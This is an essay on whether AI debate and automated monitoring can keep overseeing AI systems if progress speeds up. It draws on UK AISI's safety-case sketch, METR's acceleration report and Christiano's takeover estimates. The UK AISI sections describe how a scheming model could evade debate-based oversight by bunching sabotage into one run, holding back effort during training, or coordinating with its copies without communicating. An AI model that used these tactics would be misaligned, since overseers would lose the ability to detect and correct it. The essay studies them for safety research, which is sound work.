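Anthropic already relies on AI for most of its monitoring. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 AI agents worked at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. One automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. These agents weren't debating, but a developer who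 used debate to check work on this scale would also have to leave most of the judging to models.

Christiano, one of debate's inventors, expects this dependence to grow. He predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so people will need AI systems to review other AI systems (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

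A chain of models can also pass on mistakes. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to the telephone game, in which "check your work carefully" might turn into "make your work look carefully checked". It also cites Alzheimer's research, where a 2006 paper containing clear evidence of fraud helped steer the field for nearly twenty years. Similar drift in AI could happen within months. If each judge in a chain learned from the previous judge's verdicts, a mistake that debaters had learned to exploit could persist across generations, and later judges would be no better able to notice it.

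Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long a repeated process of this kind would last. If each round of oversight has a probability *p* of failing for good, and the rounds come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after a time of

τ × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

If each round carries an independent 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 per cent after about 69 rounds. That would take 69 years at one round a year, but less than six years at one a month.

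If it takes twenty generations to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it, the total risk is the same whether they take two years or forty, as long as *p* stays the same. But over forty years people might learn how to reduce *p*, whereas in two years they would have to get through most of the generations with the methods they had at the start.

### What debate needs time for

UK AISI's 2025 plan gives the most detailed account of the work that would have to be done along the way. It takes the form of a sketch for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI bases the argument on four claims:

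1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only a small share of the time.
3. That share stays below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The plan covers a research assistant that works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it work for perhaps 12 hours, long enough to do what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second version of the model then debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developers repeat this debate several times and use the paper only if it passes every time. They also use debates to test the system's individual actions, and they use the results in its continued training.

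#### Low stakes

The fourth claim requires what UK AISI calls a low-stakes setting. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with everything that could be lost. Retraining can then correct the system's mistakes before they add up to a disaster.

A fast takeoff could increase both quantities. Suppose developers retrain the system every week, and a new version makes 10,000 decisions a week instead of 1,000. The new version can do ten times as much damage before the next correction, unless developers also retrain it ten times as often. A more capable system may also be able to do more damage with each decision.

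UK AISI considers sabotage of the research in particular, and tries to show that it would require more bad actions than the system could take undetected in one run. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, and debate misses one bad action per run on average. If sabotage takes five bad actions and the misses occur independently, about 0.4 per cent of runs contain at least five. If a more capable system with the same error rate needs only two, about 26 per cent of runs contain enough.

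A system that chose when to misbehave could take more bad actions in a single run without raising its average error rate. For example, it could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five bad actions in the fifth, which still averages one per run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent such coordination, but UK AISI concedes that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

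#### Which claims speed threatens

The fourth claim is the most vulnerable to a fast takeoff. UK AISI itself notes that this claim could fail because the continued training that keeps the system honest may also make it more capable, and therefore able to do serious harm with fewer bad actions.

The first claim depends on ruling out exploration hacking. UK AISI calls the evidence for this an exploration guarantee, and one way it suggests to get that evidence is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Researchers would have to show that such tests work, then repeat them for every new model. The first claim also assumes that the system can't manipulate its own training by predicting how each update will change it. UK AISI considers this assumption reasonable only because the plan excludes extremely superhuman systems,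 but a discontinuous jump could produce such a system in one generation.

The second claim is partly mathematical, and faster AI progress wouldn't invalidate a correct proof. But the claim also depends on how often human judges make systematic mistakes, which UK AISI suggests measuring with trial debates. In a fast takeoff, the results of these trials may soon stop applying, because newer debaters could be much better at finding the judges' weak points.

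Speed threatens the third claim less if the change is gradual, because continued training is meant to handle unfamiliar questions. That training works only if developers can run the debates and update the model fast enough to keep up.

UK AISI doesn't think present techniques are enough to make a strong argument from this plan. It also expects the low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

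### Planning for a smaller gap

Defenders of debate can reply that supervising a vastly superhuman system is the wrong task to plan for. The forum commenter thought debate could supervise schemers slightly smarter than people, and UK AISI similarly designed its plan for a system only slightly better than people. Used carefully, such a system might do the alignment research needed to make its successors safe. If this works, people will never have to judge a debate between systems far more capable than they are, because better methods will have replaced debate by then.

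Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, takes a similar view of alignment research in general. He does not claim that the problem of superhuman AI is already solved, but Transformer reports that he sees a "much easier" first goal in building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

This reply assumes there will be a period when AI is good enough to do the research but still weak enough to supervise. A fast takeoff shortens that period, but may not reduce the amount of research done by as much. At 12 hours a run, one of UK AISI's datacentres could complete 60 runs in a month, equal to 60 to 120 weeks of human work. The developers would have 60 papers to understand and act on. UK AISI's figures for human labour also leave out the computing time that experiments need, which a faster researcher can't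 always reduce.

A discontinuous takeoff is a greater problem for this plan because it might skip the useful period altogether. A system too weak to do alignment research could be followed by one too strong for anyone to supervise.

UK AISI has also considered how to extend debate to high-stakes settings. The system could propose many possible actions, and debates could test them before it carried any out. Developers would then catch some errors before they did damage, without waiting for the next round of training. UK AISI says this would help but wouldn't by itself show that the remaining errors were harmless.

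### Is AI research speeding up?

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on AI speeding up AI research. The best evidence on this comes from a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the change, and attributes most of it to the use of AI. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

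METR's overall estimate has a wider range than the index alone, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, that share implies it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

Anthropic's figures also show AI doing more of the work. In August 2026, its model Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26 per cent of the AI research work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Business Today notes that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. These figures don't directly show how much faster the work gets done.

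#### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

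The index may also exaggerate progress. Infobae reports that it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The focus on easily checked tasks matters especially for debate, since people need debate most for work they can't easily check. If AI is improving more slowly at such work, the gap between debaters and judges may be growing more slowly too.

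Staff at Anthropic reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, research overall might be only about twice as fast. Suppose half of a project's time used to go on work that AI now makes 12 times as fast, and half on waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The project would then take 54 per cent as long as before, so research would move about 1.8 times as fast.

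Earlier measurements of individual programmers found much less benefit from AI. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 per cent less time, and the intervals for both groups include no effect. METR thinks these results may understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were less likely to be in the study.

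A METR review in May (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to assess the risk. The sample was small, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating their own gains from AI. The review also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do research entirely alone. METR's November findings suggest that this acceleration occurred.

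#### Choosing a measure

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including a combined mathematics score, Epoch's own capability index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so growth from one hour to two counts as much progress as growth from two hours to four. On this scale, doubling at regular intervals is a constant pace, and progress accelerates only when the intervals get shorter.

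Revenue can also be misleading when companies are combined. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate rose.

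Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

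#### Larger steps or less time

A doubled pace could affect debate in two ways. If Anthropic trained new models as often as before, each would be about twice as far ahead of its predecessor. If it trained them twice as often, the gap between models would stay the same, but people would have half as long to check each model.

The evidence so far suggests that checking time is the more immediate problem. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. It was therefore finishing new models during METR's 11-week investigation. Frequent models could provide the intermediate generations that nested oversight needs, as long as each one is only a little stronger than the last. But people outside the company see only the released models, so they may see a jump where the company sees gradual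 progress.

This is not yet a fast takeoff. At twice the earlier pace, ten years of progress would take five. A fast takeoff would require the acceleration to continue, with each improvement in AI speeding up the next. METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

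### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave his assessment in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real risk is much lower, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He has no quantitative model and calls any such number a subjective opinion.

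His second lecture was about the speed of AI progress. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI systems now completed about 40 per cent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Two months before the lecture, he had thought a sustained acceleration was about as likely as not. He now put the probability at about two in three, but he had little confidence in the data behind that estimate.

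He also claimed that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. BetaKit reports that he thinks this could happen, but that he considers machine learning messier and more limited by computing power. Much of mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so similarly fast progress in machine learning is less certain. It would also be harder for debate to handle, because the judge would have to assess research plans and ambiguous experiments as well as proofs.

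In a podcast interview the same month, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slowed development. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was expecting progress to be slower than it has been.

These numbers are unstable. Infobae notes that in September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, also as personal judgements. By the time of the podcast, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. A sceptic could reasonably object that he changed his mind within weeks, based on a noisy index and a report with most of its best evidence removed.

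Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they work on security and on ways of recognising danger. He worries that waiting until systems are very powerful would make a pause harder, because someone might steal the models or the methods used to build them. A slowdown would give debate researchers time to test human judges against stronger debaters and to learn whether exploration guarantees are possible. If developers were forced to pause after a jump in ability, it might be too late for either, because the system they most needed to test would already exist.
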